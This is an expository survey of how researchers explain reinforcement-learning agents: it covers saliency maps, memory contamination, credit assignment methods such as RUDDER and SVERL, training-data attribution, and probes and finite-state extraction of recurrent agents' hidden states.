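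Wang and colleagues recorded episodes, added noise to a single frame and ran the altered recording through the agent. The later frames were unchanged, so any later change in the agent's preferences had to come through its memory. In CartPole, one noisy frame could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. The researchers call this contamination of the recurrent state.

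Noise might disturb the image-processing layers more than the memory. A second test therefore shuffled the first few frames of an episode without altering the images, so the agent saw only frames it could normally see. Its later preferences still changed. Shuffling also affected a transformer on CartPole, even though the transformer has no recurrent state.

In these tests, changing an old frame altered later choices, so the sensitivity belongs to the network and is not an artefact of differentiation. However, the corner-pixel agent would also fail the noise test, so the tests do not establish that the agents rely on old frames during normal play. To check this, researchers could find two ordinary episodes of a fully observed game that reach the same frame by different routes, and compare the Q-values. Any difference would be smearing that affects the agent in practice. The published examples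 also come from individual episodes, so they do not show how often a bad frame changes an action or how much reward the agent loses as a result.

Recurrent language models provide a case where the dependence is clearly real. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, compared a model's prediction from a whole text with its prediction from the recent part alone:

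$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot\mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's set of probabilities for the next word fragment and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. This is in effect a window ablation that compares predictions instead of rewards, and it uses no gradients. Models trained on texts of 2,048 fragments made worse predictions when they were 8,192 fragments into a text, and those predictions depended heavily on the very first fragments. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute this to hidden states that the models never reached in training. A further 500 training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original number, largely removed the problem when the models began each text with the final state from another one. The dependence was therefore a result of what the models had learned.

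Contamination does not always last. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes experiments on recurrent agents in mazes and in Procgen, a set of randomly generated games. The experiments disturbed the hidden state once and left the observations alone. The state tended to return to a stable cycle, though in the games Bossfight and Bigfish it could wander for a long time first.

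The memory's step-to-step derivative helps explain the difference, because it governs how fast both remembered cues and disturbances fade. To recall a cue for a hundred steps, an agent needs some part of its memory to decay very slowly, and the effect of a bad frame that reaches that part will last as long as the effect of a useful one.

### When the gradient misses an early frame

Traced gradients can also err in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Ismail and colleagues described earlier, an LSTM classified noisy sequences almost perfectly using a block in the middle, but its gradient map did not overlap the block. They call this vanishing saliency. It can happen if, for example, a memory stores a cue $c$, either +1 or −1, as $\tanh(5c)$. At $c=1$ the derivative is about 0.0009, so a gradient method predicts that changing the cue to −1 would lower the stored number by 0.0018. It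 would actually fall by 2.0, from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1. When a network stores a fact in a way that small disturbances cannot alter, the gradient with respect to the fact's source is also close to zero.

A map that is blank over the early steps is sometimes right. When Ismail and colleagues put the block at the start of the sequence, the LSTM's map again missed it completely, but the network was right only 53.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing between two classes. It had not learned to use the block. The two maps look equally empty, and we can tell which one is misleading only by checking the network's accuracy.

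They found the same problem with brain scans. An LSTM had to identify the task a person was performing from a recording that continued into a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period contained nothing useful. Yet more than 70 percent of the features in the top tenth of the LSTM's maps came from that period, the most recent part of the recording. Removing the top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the features marked by a different network's maps lowered it by 6 percent. The LSTM therefore depended more on inputs that its own maps ranked lower.

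That other network used their proposed remedy, input-cell attention. At each step, its LSTM layer receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which gives gradients a short route back to early steps. In the block experiments, the overlap between the map and the block rose from at most 0.019 to between 0.10 and 0.12. But the remedy changes the network, so researchers cannot use it to explain an agent that is already trained.

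Another approach, temporal saliency rescaling, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the map. As *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) describes it, the method masks each time step and measures how much the whole map changes, then does the same for individual features and multiplies the two scores. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that the problem still occurs in intensive-care data, where maps computed during circulatory failure did not retain the contributions of earlier steps, which made it hard to trace how the warning signs had developed.

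Vanishing saliency may also distort Temporal Range. An agent that depended only on the first frame of a 32-step window would have a range of 31. The LSTM had a perfect return on Repeat First but a range of 12.5. If its window began at the start of the episode, the gradients must have understated its dependence on the first frame, the only one it needed.

Changing a frame and checking whether the decision changes guards against both smearing and vanishing. If the frame has a high score, its replacement should come from ordinary play, since noise can provoke a response that normal frames never would. If it has a low score, the change should be large, such as swapping one cue for the other, because small changes don't affect a firmly stored fact.

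### What the trace does not contain

With those checks, tracing supplies the inputs that a single-frame map leaves out, but it still treats the memory as a channel between frames and actions. For example, one version of the recall agent might store the cue and work out the turn at the junction, while another decides on the turn as soon as it sees the cue and stores that decision. Both turn the same way in every case, so their traced gradients are identical, and only their hidden states differ. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a similar objection, arguing that no flat list of scores can faithfully explain how a time-series model works in general.

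Intervening on the memory itself tests its contents more directly. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), the agent is a transformer that carries a fixed-size summary of its past and overwrites it at regular intervals. When researchers cleared the summary, blocked access to it, or transplanted one from elsewhere, the agent's decisions changed accordingly. A transplant shows that the stored content affects decisions even when all the recent frames are the same. Researchers have to read the hidden state to find out what that content represents.

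The trace also stops at the decision, so it is the same whether or not the recall agent's turn ever leads to a reward.

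## Assigning credit for rewards that arrive later

Researchers use "credit" to describe which input influenced an action, which earlier action led to a reward, and which training experience made the policy act as it did. These are different questions, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another.

### A key at step 2 and a door at step 50

Suppose a key is placed at random to the left or right of an agent's starting position. At step 2 the agent steps to one side. If the key is there, the agent picks it up. Otherwise a gate shuts and the key is out of reach for the rest of the episode. At step 50 the agent reaches a door, which opens and gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward has a discounted value of $0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$ at step 2.

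| Question | What a test would change | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Which input moved this action? | The frame at step 2 | The position of the key |
| Which earlier action earned the reward? | The move at step 2 | Picking up the key |
| Which training experience made the policy act this way? | The episodes used in training | Perhaps the first episode in which the agent opened the door |

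A saliency map of a trained agent at step 2 marks the key, because hiding the key removes the agent's reason to prefer one side. But the map doesn't show that taking the key earned the reward. If the designer replaced the door with one that opens without a key, the network, the frame and the map at step 2 would stay the same, but the agent would no longer need the key. A value map has the same problem, since it describes the agent's prediction, which may be out of date.

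Maps from later steps don't supply the missing information. After step 2, the best move is always towards the door, since an agent without the key loses nothing by going there. The agent's moves near the door therefore need not depend on the key, and the gradient of its action at step 50 with respect to the frame at step 2 can be zero.

### Memory length and credit length

The definitions of memory length and credit length by Ni and colleagues make this gap measurable. In symbols, the credit length of a situation is

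$$c = \min\{\,n : G_n(a^*) > G_n(a') \text{ for every worse action } a'\,\}$$

where $G_n(a)$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent starts with action $a$, and $a^*$ is a best action. In the key example, stepping to the correct side and stepping to the wrong side earn the same amount for 48 steps. They differ from the 49th, so the credit length is 49.

The policy's memory length is only 1, because the current frame always contains enough to choose the next move, but the value estimate needs a longer memory. At step 40, the door's reward is worth about 0.90 to an agent with the key and nothing to an agent without it. If the screen doesn't show whether the agent has the key, the value estimate must use frames from around step 2. This dependence is legitimate, unlike value smearing in fully observed games.

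Ni and colleagues separated the two lengths in experiments by pairing the Passive T-Maze with an Active T-Maze. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. In the active version, that information is one step behind the start, so the agent must first step back to see it. Stepping back doesn't affect the agent's reward until the final turn, so the credit length rises from 1 to the length of the whole episode.

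In the Passive T-Maze, transformers managed 1,500 steps, but LSTM agents began to fail at 250, scoring below the 0.5 that the best agent without memory gets by guessing. In the Active T-Maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The passive version had shown that the transformers had enough memory, and their returns in the active version were too high for agents that had not reached the junction. Ni and colleagues concluded that credit assignment was the obstacle.

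They found a similar pattern in Key-to-Door, a pixel-based game in which the agent reaches a key, collects apples for a while and then reaches a door. Transformers did better than LSTMs at credit lengths of about 100, and extra layers helped at lengths up to 120, but neither kind of agent did well at 250. The experiments used fairly small transformers and standard training methods, so larger networks or other algorithms might do better.

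The definition also leaves out how much other rewards vary, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent in the key example collects apples on the way, and its total from apples varies with a standard deviation of 5. It would need about 200 episodes with the key and 200 without before the difference of 1 reached two standard errors, but the credit length would still be 49.

### RUDDER: attribution over a whole episode

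Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, treated the search for the decisive action as an attribution problem. Their method explains the return of a whole episode instead of one decision, and it scores time steps instead of pixels. It works as follows:

1. Train an LSTM on completed episodes to predict the total reward of the episode. The LSTM makes a new prediction $\hat g_t$ after every step, using only what has happened so far.
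2. Subtract each prediction from the next one to get $r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$.
3. Give the agent $r_t$ at step $t$ in place of the original reward. If the last prediction misses the true total, add the remainder at the end.

Suppose a half-trained agent steps to the correct side half the time, and reaches the door in 80 percent of the episodes in which it has the key. Without discounting, the expected return at the start is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If nothing on the way reveals whether the agent will reach the door, a successful episode looks like this:

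| Step | Predicted return after the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 (picks up the key) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 to 49 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 (opens the door) | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the agent steps to the wrong side, the prediction falls from 0.4 to 0 and the reward at step 2 is −0.4. The rewards for the two moves therefore differ by 0.8 immediately, instead of 48 steps later, and this equals the difference in their expected returns.

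Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards leaves the best policy unchanged in finite episodes without discounting, because the rewards in each episode still add up to the original total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy can change. For example, an agent choosing between the key and an immediate reward of 0.7 should take the 0.7, since the key is worth 0.62 after discounting. If the method moved the whole reward of 1 to step 2 and the agent kept discounting, it would choose the key.

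A second difficulty resembles the problem with single-frame maps. If the screen shows a key icon from the pick-up onwards, the LSTM can predict the reward from the last frame alone and never learn to store the pick-up, so the pick-up gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and discuss it with their own key-and-door example. They address it by giving the LSTM the difference between successive states. The icon appears in that difference only at the pick-up, so the LSTM has to store it. In Atari games they supplied the current frame as well as the difference, so the problem could still occur there.

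The tests of RUDDER mainly measured how fast agents learned. In a grid task called Trace-Back, only the first two moves affect a reward at the end. RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes to solve it with a delay of 6 steps, and only slightly more with a delay of 20. Q(λ), a standard method that passes reward information back through recent steps, needed 14,720 episodes with the shorter delay and 186,874 with the longer one.

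The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a common training algorithm, and ran each game with three random seeds. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were large in games with long delays, such as Bowling (from 56 to 192) and Seaquest (from 1,616 to 4,770). Scores fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 28,763 to 16,631 in Q\*bert. The researchers traced most of the failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout, produced spurious rewards in Hero and was affected by explaining away in Double Dunk.

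Faster learning is indirect evidence that the method credits the right steps. Visualizations give direct evidence by showing where the redistributed reward fell. In Bowling, it fell on the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, and in Venture, it fell on entering a room with treasure.

A change in the prediction can also come from information about something the agent didn't cause. Suppose a lamp lights up at step 10 whenever the door is in working order. The prediction rises at step 10, so the agent's action at that step receives a reward. Training can still work, because every action available at that step gets the same bonus on average. But a person who read the redistributed rewards as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the agent did something useful at step 10. Replaying the episode with a different action at that step would reveal the mistake.

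Later methods drop the step-by-step prediction. Some learn a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). Another divides the return equally among all the steps. In the key example, each step of a successful episode would get 0.02. Over many episodes, the correct move at step 2 would average 0.016 and the wrong move 0, so an agent could still learn from these rewards. They would be useless for explaining any single episode, because every step in it gets the same reward.

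### Explaining an action and explaining its outcome

RUDDER scores steps and leaves open what in the frame mattered. Shapley-value methods score the features of the frame, and the version by Beechey and colleagues can explain the return as well as the action. They call it SVERL. For the action, it asks how likely the agent would be to choose $a$ in state $s$ if it could see only a subset $C$ of the features:

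$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

When only some features are visible, the method uses the agent's average behaviour over all the states it visits that look the same on those features. To explain the outcome, it measures the expected return when the agent follows this averaged behaviour whenever it is in state $s$ and its usual policy everywhere else. To explain the prediction, it averages the agent's value estimate over the same states, without changing the agent's behaviour. The Shapley calculation then divides each quantity among the features.

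If we hide only the key's position at step 2 from a fully trained agent that always reaches the door, its probability of stepping to the correct side falls from 1 to 0.5, and its expected return falls from 0.62 to 0.31. Its predicted return doesn't change, because the agent predicts 0.62 whichever side the key is on.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right, but both turns reach the destination by equally long routes. The sign's direction and distance each contribute 0.25 to the probability of turning right and nothing to the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn leaves the map, and the sign's direction and distance each contribute 2.5 to the return. Someone who saw only the explanation of behaviour would think the first sign mattered as much as the second.

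These scores depend on an assumption about what the agent would do with less information. Suppose two cars both turn right when they see the whole sign. If the first would guess without the arrow, the arrow gets a score of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If the second could also recognise the junction from the distance alone, the arrow and the distance each get 0.25. The two cars behave identically on the road, so we cannot tell which scores are correct just by watching them.

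"Outcome" also has a narrow meaning here, because the method measures only how much *seeing* a feature helps the agent act. Suppose the agent is one step from the door and the screen shows the key icon. Hiding the icon wouldn't change the agent's move, so the icon contributes nothing to the return, even though the door would stay shut without the key. An experimenter would have to take the key away to test how much the key itself matters in the game.

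Beechey and colleagues validated SVERL by calculating exact values in small games and comparing them with what a careful player would expect. In Minesweeper, the highest score went to the one square that showed where the second mine was. In a noughts-and-crosses position where the agent had to block, the opponent's two marks scored highest for their effect on the outcome, but every square scored zero for its effect on the prediction, because every game between these players ends in a draw. The values can also show that an intuition is wrong. In a taxi game in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, seeing the destination before picking up the passenger lowers the expected return, because a taxi that sees the destination but not the passenger's location tends to set off too early.

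Exact calculation is possible only in small games, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the values instead. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01. In a version with at least 280 billion states, training converged reliably, but there were no exact values to compare with. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

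### Finding the steps that decide an episode

Another group of methods looks for the few time steps on which an episode's result depends. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict an episode's final reward, then read the important steps from the fitted model. They tested the explanations on Atari games and simulated robots, and used them to find weaknesses in policies and correct errors. Like RUDDER, EDGE learns from what tends to accompany success, so the lamp at step 10 could mislead it too.

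StateMask intervenes on the agent's actions instead. In 2023, Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained a second network that decides, at each step, whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. As *RICE* (2024) describes it, the second network tries to minimise

$$\lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \rvert$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total reward and $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is its expected total with the random actions included. Steps where the agent can act at random without loss are unimportant, and the rest are critical. The objective alone isn't enough, because never interfering also gives a difference of zero. The network needs some additional incentive to randomise as many steps as it can.

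In the key example, a random move at step 2 halves the trained agent's chance of opening the door. A random move at step 20 sets the agent back one step, which it can make up if it has time, and a random move at the door only delays the reward. StateMask would therefore mark step 2 as critical and the moment of the reward as unimportant.

The method has a built-in check, since the agent must keep its reward while the second network randomises the supposedly unimportant steps. *RICE* also uses the scores to improve agents whose training has stalled. But redundancy can make the choice of critical steps arbitrary. If the agent could pick up a spare key at step 10, it would need only one of the two pick-ups, and the network could randomise either one and mark the other as critical. Two runs might then disagree, and both would satisfy the objective.

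Critical-step methods can also target a specific event. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes such a method, HXP, which ranks the actions in an episode by their importance to a stated condition at the end, such as the agent's success or failure. In the example with the key, the condition could be that the door is open.

### Tracing behaviour back to training

To explain why the agent learned to seek the key, researchers have to change the training data and see how the policy changes, because nothing in the current episode explains it. Deshmukh and colleagues did this in 2023 for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, describes their procedure. Deshmukh's team turned each recorded trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and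 rewards in an episode, into a list of numbers and grouped similar trajectories into clusters. They then removed one cluster at a time, trained a new policy on the rest and compared its action with the original policy's. A cluster tends to get the credit if removing it changes the action a lot but changes the overall data set only a little.

Removing clusters makes sense because single episodes are often redundant. If 200 recorded episodes show the agent taking the key, deleting one of them will hardly affect the policy. Each cluster requires a new round of training. The checks in the reproducibility study include how much the retrained policies' action values differ from the original's, and the policies' expected return from the starting state. These checks show that the missing data mattered, but they can't show that the method found the true cause of each decision, because that cause is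 unknown.

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can mix several behaviours. An episode with the key and the door might also contain 40 steps of wandering, and a single score for the whole episode cannot separate these behaviours. They divide trajectories into segments that each show one behaviour and attribute actions to those segments.

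Attribution is harder in online reinforcement learning, where the agent collects its own data as it learns. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) points out that an episode changes the policy, and the changed policy then produces different episodes to learn from. Scores that ignore the effect on later episodes may become less accurate with each round of training. The paper therefore measures influence only within a single round.

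*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "without this episode." Suppose the agent first opens the door by luck in episode 900. It then takes the key more often, and by episode 2,000 it has opened the door hundreds of times. If researchers delete episode 900 but keep the later episodes, the agent still learns to take the key, and episode 900 seems unimportant. If they delete it and let the agent collect new data from that point, the agent might never open the door. The two tests are the same when the training data are fixed in advance, but they can give opposite results in online learning, so researchers have to state which one they mean.

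*RL-IF* (2026) tries to measure influence across rounds by defining it as the effect of leaving data out over the course of training. It criticises earlier methods for online learning as local and heuristic. The best test so far of whether such scores identify real causes is discouraging.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause while training a small language model by reinforcement learning, much as Greydanus and colleagues had planted hint pixels. Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts (the model's recorded attempts) that had taught it the behaviour. A control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, found the right steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. It equalled or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Once the behaviour was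 well established, the fluency of the model's text also predicted it at least as well as any gradient method tested.

After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the scores for individual rollouts varied between training runs, and even between text samples from the same model. One signal held in all three runs. A method that beats chance may therefore be detecting large updates or fluent text, and results from a single training run cannot rule that out.

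## Probing the memory of recurrent agents

Two recall agents can behave identically but store different information. Suppose the floor of the corridor is either grey or blue, and a blue floor reverses the meaning of the cue. One agent might store the cue and the floor colour until it reaches the junction, while another works out the turn immediately and stores only that. Researchers can tell them apart only by examining their hidden states.

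A hidden state is harder to interpret than a frame. Each pixel has a place on the screen, so a person can see what a saliency map marks. The numbers in an LSTM layer have no such layout, and nobody knows in advance what any of them represents. Researchers therefore have to propose a fact the agent might store and test for it with a probe.

The choice of probe affects the answer. Write the cue as $c = \pm 1$ and the floor colour as $s = \pm 1$, so that the correct turn is $cs$. A linear probe for the turn would always be right on the agent that stores $cs$. On the agent that stores $c$ and $s$ separately, it could be right in at most three of the four cases, because no weighted sum of $c$ and $s$ always has the same sign as their product. A more complex probe that could multiply the two numbers would always be right on both agents, so it could not show which of them had already worked out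 the turn.

### What a convincing probe needs

A probe of memory needs a baseline that uses only the current frame. In Pong, the ball's position may be enough to guess its direction 80 percent of the time. If a probe of the hidden state is right 90 percent of the time, only the additional 10 points are evidence that the agent remembers earlier frames.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, measured this difference in Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current camera image, the previous one and a written instruction. It has no recurrent hidden state, but the same problem arises. A linear probe of the activations for the previous image explained 0.389 of the variation in what that image had shown. Liao and Cao then subtracted everything that a probe of the current image could predict and tried to read the remainder:

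$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2\big(\text{probe}(h),\; s_{t-1} - \hat s_{t-1\mid t}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activations, $s_{t-1}$ is the contents of the previous image, and $\hat s_{t-1\mid t}$ is the estimate of those contents from the current image. The best of 81 probe designs explained 1.9% of the variation. Almost everything the first probe decoded was also available in the current image.

A control task tests whether the probe computes answers itself instead of reading them from the agent's memory. Researchers could divide the Pong screen into squares and give each square a random label, "up" or "down". Storing these labels wouldn't help the agent play, so a probe that learns them well is powerful enough to construct answers the agent never computed. Liao and Cao used a simpler control and shuffled the labels, which brought the probe's score down to about zero and rules out overfitting.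 Comparing the agent with an untrained copy is also useful, because even a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of its inputs.

Finally, showing that the agent uses the information requires an intervention. Liao and Cao replaced the activations for the previous image with those from another episode and measured how far the robot's action changed. Octo-Small generates its actions partly at random, so they also replaced activations with identical copies and subtracted the change this produced. Blacking out the current image completely made the action depend significantly more on the previous one, but blurring it or hiding part of it had no significant effect. These tests concern the contents of one earlier image, and Liao and Cao acknowledge that a policy might store something more abstract, such as its progress through a task.

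### Turning Atari agents into finite-state machines

Probes test one proposed fact at a time. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead tried to describe an agent's whole memory as a short list of states. Their agents played deterministic versions of six Atari games, received one frame at a time and had a hidden state of 32 numbers. The method has five steps:

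1. Run the trained agent and record its hidden states and the features it extracts from each frame.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each unit in the compressed layer, called a quantised bottleneck, can only be −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through a bottleneck. If its play suffers, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
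4. Run the agent again and record which memory state follows each combination of memory state and observation. The resulting table is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with one action attached to each state.
5. Merge states with a standard algorithm that looks for the smallest machine consistent with the table.

The units need a special activation function because the usual one, $\tanh(x)$, is steep around zero and rarely settles there. Koul and colleagues used $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, whose slope at zero is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, making 0 a stable value.

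They checked the method on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. It recovered that machine in 11 of 12 trials. In Atari, they tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each game:

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | Memory states before merging | Memory states after | Distinct observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
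| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In the Pong machine, each observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent did not need its memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation, so they ignored the screen. The Freeway agent moved up at every step, while the Bowling agent played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. The other three machines appeared to use both memory and the screen.

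The Breakout and Space Invaders machines are less reliable as explanations because they scored well below the agents they describe. The autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. For example, after clearing the first wall in Breakout, the player must press a button to continue, but the machine never pressed it.

### What merging the states concealed

Two years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the last step, merging states, had made the machines misleading. Merging preserves the machine's actions without regard to what its states mean, and frames from very different moments of a game ended up in the same state. The researchers went back to the large machines and simplified only the diagrams, for instance by replacing a long unbranching series of states with a single arrow. This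 left the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states.

Some machines had no decision points before merging. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and never branched, so it played a fixed series of actions. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points. One Pong machine similarly went from 383 states with no decision points to three states that were all decision points.

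A likely reason is that the transition table is mostly empty. With 383 states and 369 observations, the Pong table has 141,327 cells, and a game that always follows the same course fills very few of them. The merging algorithm can treat the empty cells however makes the machine smallest. In such a game, either the screen or a step counter in memory is enough to identify the current moment, so a machine that reads only the screen and one that reads only its memory can both fit the same record.

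Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the remaining decision points mattered. They removed one branch at a time, sent the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not fall. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In Space Invaders, they removed as many as 102, and the machine still scored 1,820.

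Their Pong example shows how an attribution map could have misled them. The machine had one key decision point, reached once per round, that led to three different loops of actions. To find out what separated two of the branches, they used integrated gradients with a frame from one branch as the baseline for a frame from the other. The two frames were almost identical. The ball starts each odd-numbered round in a very slightly different place from each even-numbered one, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each, either of which would have won the point. The map marked the ball and the tips of the paddles, which made it look as if the agent was choosing a shot.

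This supports Greydanus and colleagues' explanation of why the ball was missing from their Pong map, at least for agents trained on a deterministic game. An agent that plays a fixed series of actions still relies on its hidden state to track its place in the series, and a map of the current frame doesn't show this. It is uncertain whether their own agent played a deterministic version.

The pruning test shows that a fixed series of actions would have been enough, but not that the original network ignored the screen, since the Pong agent did respond to the ball's position. In less predictable tasks, the observations were necessary. A machine that lands a simulated spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, episodes passed through mostly different states, and the method produced no machine that a person could easily analyse.

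### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Researchers can make memory necessary by removing most of what an agent can observe. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step, the agent received only the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading, its previous action, and, when it was close, its distance from the goal. It had no sensor for detecting collisions with walls.

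These agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes in houses they had never visited, while agents without memory almost never did. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the most recent observations to find out how much history the agents used. Performance improved as they included more observations, up to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

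A linear probe of the hidden state detected with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe of only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers reached 96 percent. Wijmans and colleagues compared this with 50 percent for guessing, which is too low a baseline. Turning on the spot does not cause a collision, and the agent receives its previous action as an input, so a probe of the current input alone would do better than chance. However, the current input doesn't include the agent's previous position, which the agent would need to detect that a step forward had failed.

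Researchers tested whether an agent's memory contained a map by transplanting it into another agent. After the first agent had travelled from a start to a goal, they copied its final hidden state into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories. The second agent had the same start and goal. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first agent. This measure compares the path taken with the shortest one and counts failures as zero.

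Two controls show how much of this improvement came from the memory. In one, the second agents started with an empty memory. In the other, they received a memory from an untrained network that Wijmans and colleagues had moved along the same path. Agents given the trained memory scored about 13 points higher than those in either control, so roughly 9 of the 22 points had other causes. One of these is that the second agents attempted only journeys that the first agents had completed.

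The transplanted memory held more than a record of the route. It helped the second agents equally on the way from the goal back to the start, and they cut out detours and crossed floor that the first agents had never touched. But because the second agents had learned to read the memory, the experiment works partly like a very capable probe. It shows that the hidden state contains usable information about the house, but the first agent may not have used all of it to choose its own moves.

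Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw the floor plan from the hidden state. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for drawings from an untrained agent's memory. When they repeated this with agents that had a depth camera, the overlap was 40.1 percent for the trained agent and 42.9 percent for the untrained one. On a different measure the trained agent did better, by 61.8 to 53.1 percent, so they drew no conclusion about whether sighted agents store maps.

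### Two hundred questions about Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed agents that played Capture the Flag, a much richer game. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home through a three-dimensional maze that changes every game. The agents saw the maze from a player's viewpoint and kept their memory in two LSTMs that updated at different speeds and in an additional memory store.

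Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, and asked each about five moments ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They trained a linear probe for each of the 200 combinations on 4.5 million game situations. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a situation where the answer was yes above one where it was no, so guessing gives 50 percent. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91 percent for their best agent and 70 percent for a simpler agent trained only against itself.

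They compared trained agents with an untrained one, which helps to show what learning contributed. They did not report a baseline that used only the current frame. The screen displays the status of the flags, so a probe might read some answers from the current input. They also did not change the hidden state to see whether the agent's play changed. Their results show that the agents' internal activity contains a great deal of information about the game, but not how much of it is memory or how much affects the agents' decisions.

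A map of one frame is a poor guide to what a network stores. For example, one neuron indicated throughout whether an opponent held the flag, but used different parts of the frame at different times. Its gradient map first marked the opponent carrying the flag, then both opponents two steps later, and then the on-screen text two steps after that, when the flag was back at its base.

### A visible item that the agent did not need

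The tool *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) lets researchers study a saliency map together with an agent's hidden state, or memory. It draws the memory as a heat map, with one row for each of its 128 numbers and one column for each time step, alongside the agent's view, path and action probabilities. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf tried it on an agent in the game Doom that had to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. Picking up an item too early ended the episode.

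Three experts in reinforcement learning explored recordings of the agent. One found an episode in which the sphere came into view before the agent had collected the red armour. The saliency map did not mark the sphere, and the memory did not visibly change. The expert first thought that the agent had failed to perceive the sphere. Later, after collecting the other three items, the agent came across the sphere again. This time the map marked the sphere, and both the memory and the agent's behaviour changed.

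Both saliency maps were probably correct. The sphere was irrelevant to the agent's next move when it first appeared and decisive when it appeared again. By then, the agent's record of the items it held had changed. A map of the current frame holds that record fixed, so it can show that the sphere has started to matter but not why.

The unchanged memory is harder to interpret. The experts concluded that the agent stored which items it had collected but not where it had seen the others. However, a small change spread over 128 rows would be hard to see in a heat map. A probe for the sphere's position, trained on the steps after the agent has passed it, would be a better test. To test the explanation for the agent's change in behaviour, researchers could copy the hidden state from late in the episode into the moment when the sphere first appeared. If the record of collected items controls what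 the agent seeks, the agent should then head for the sphere.

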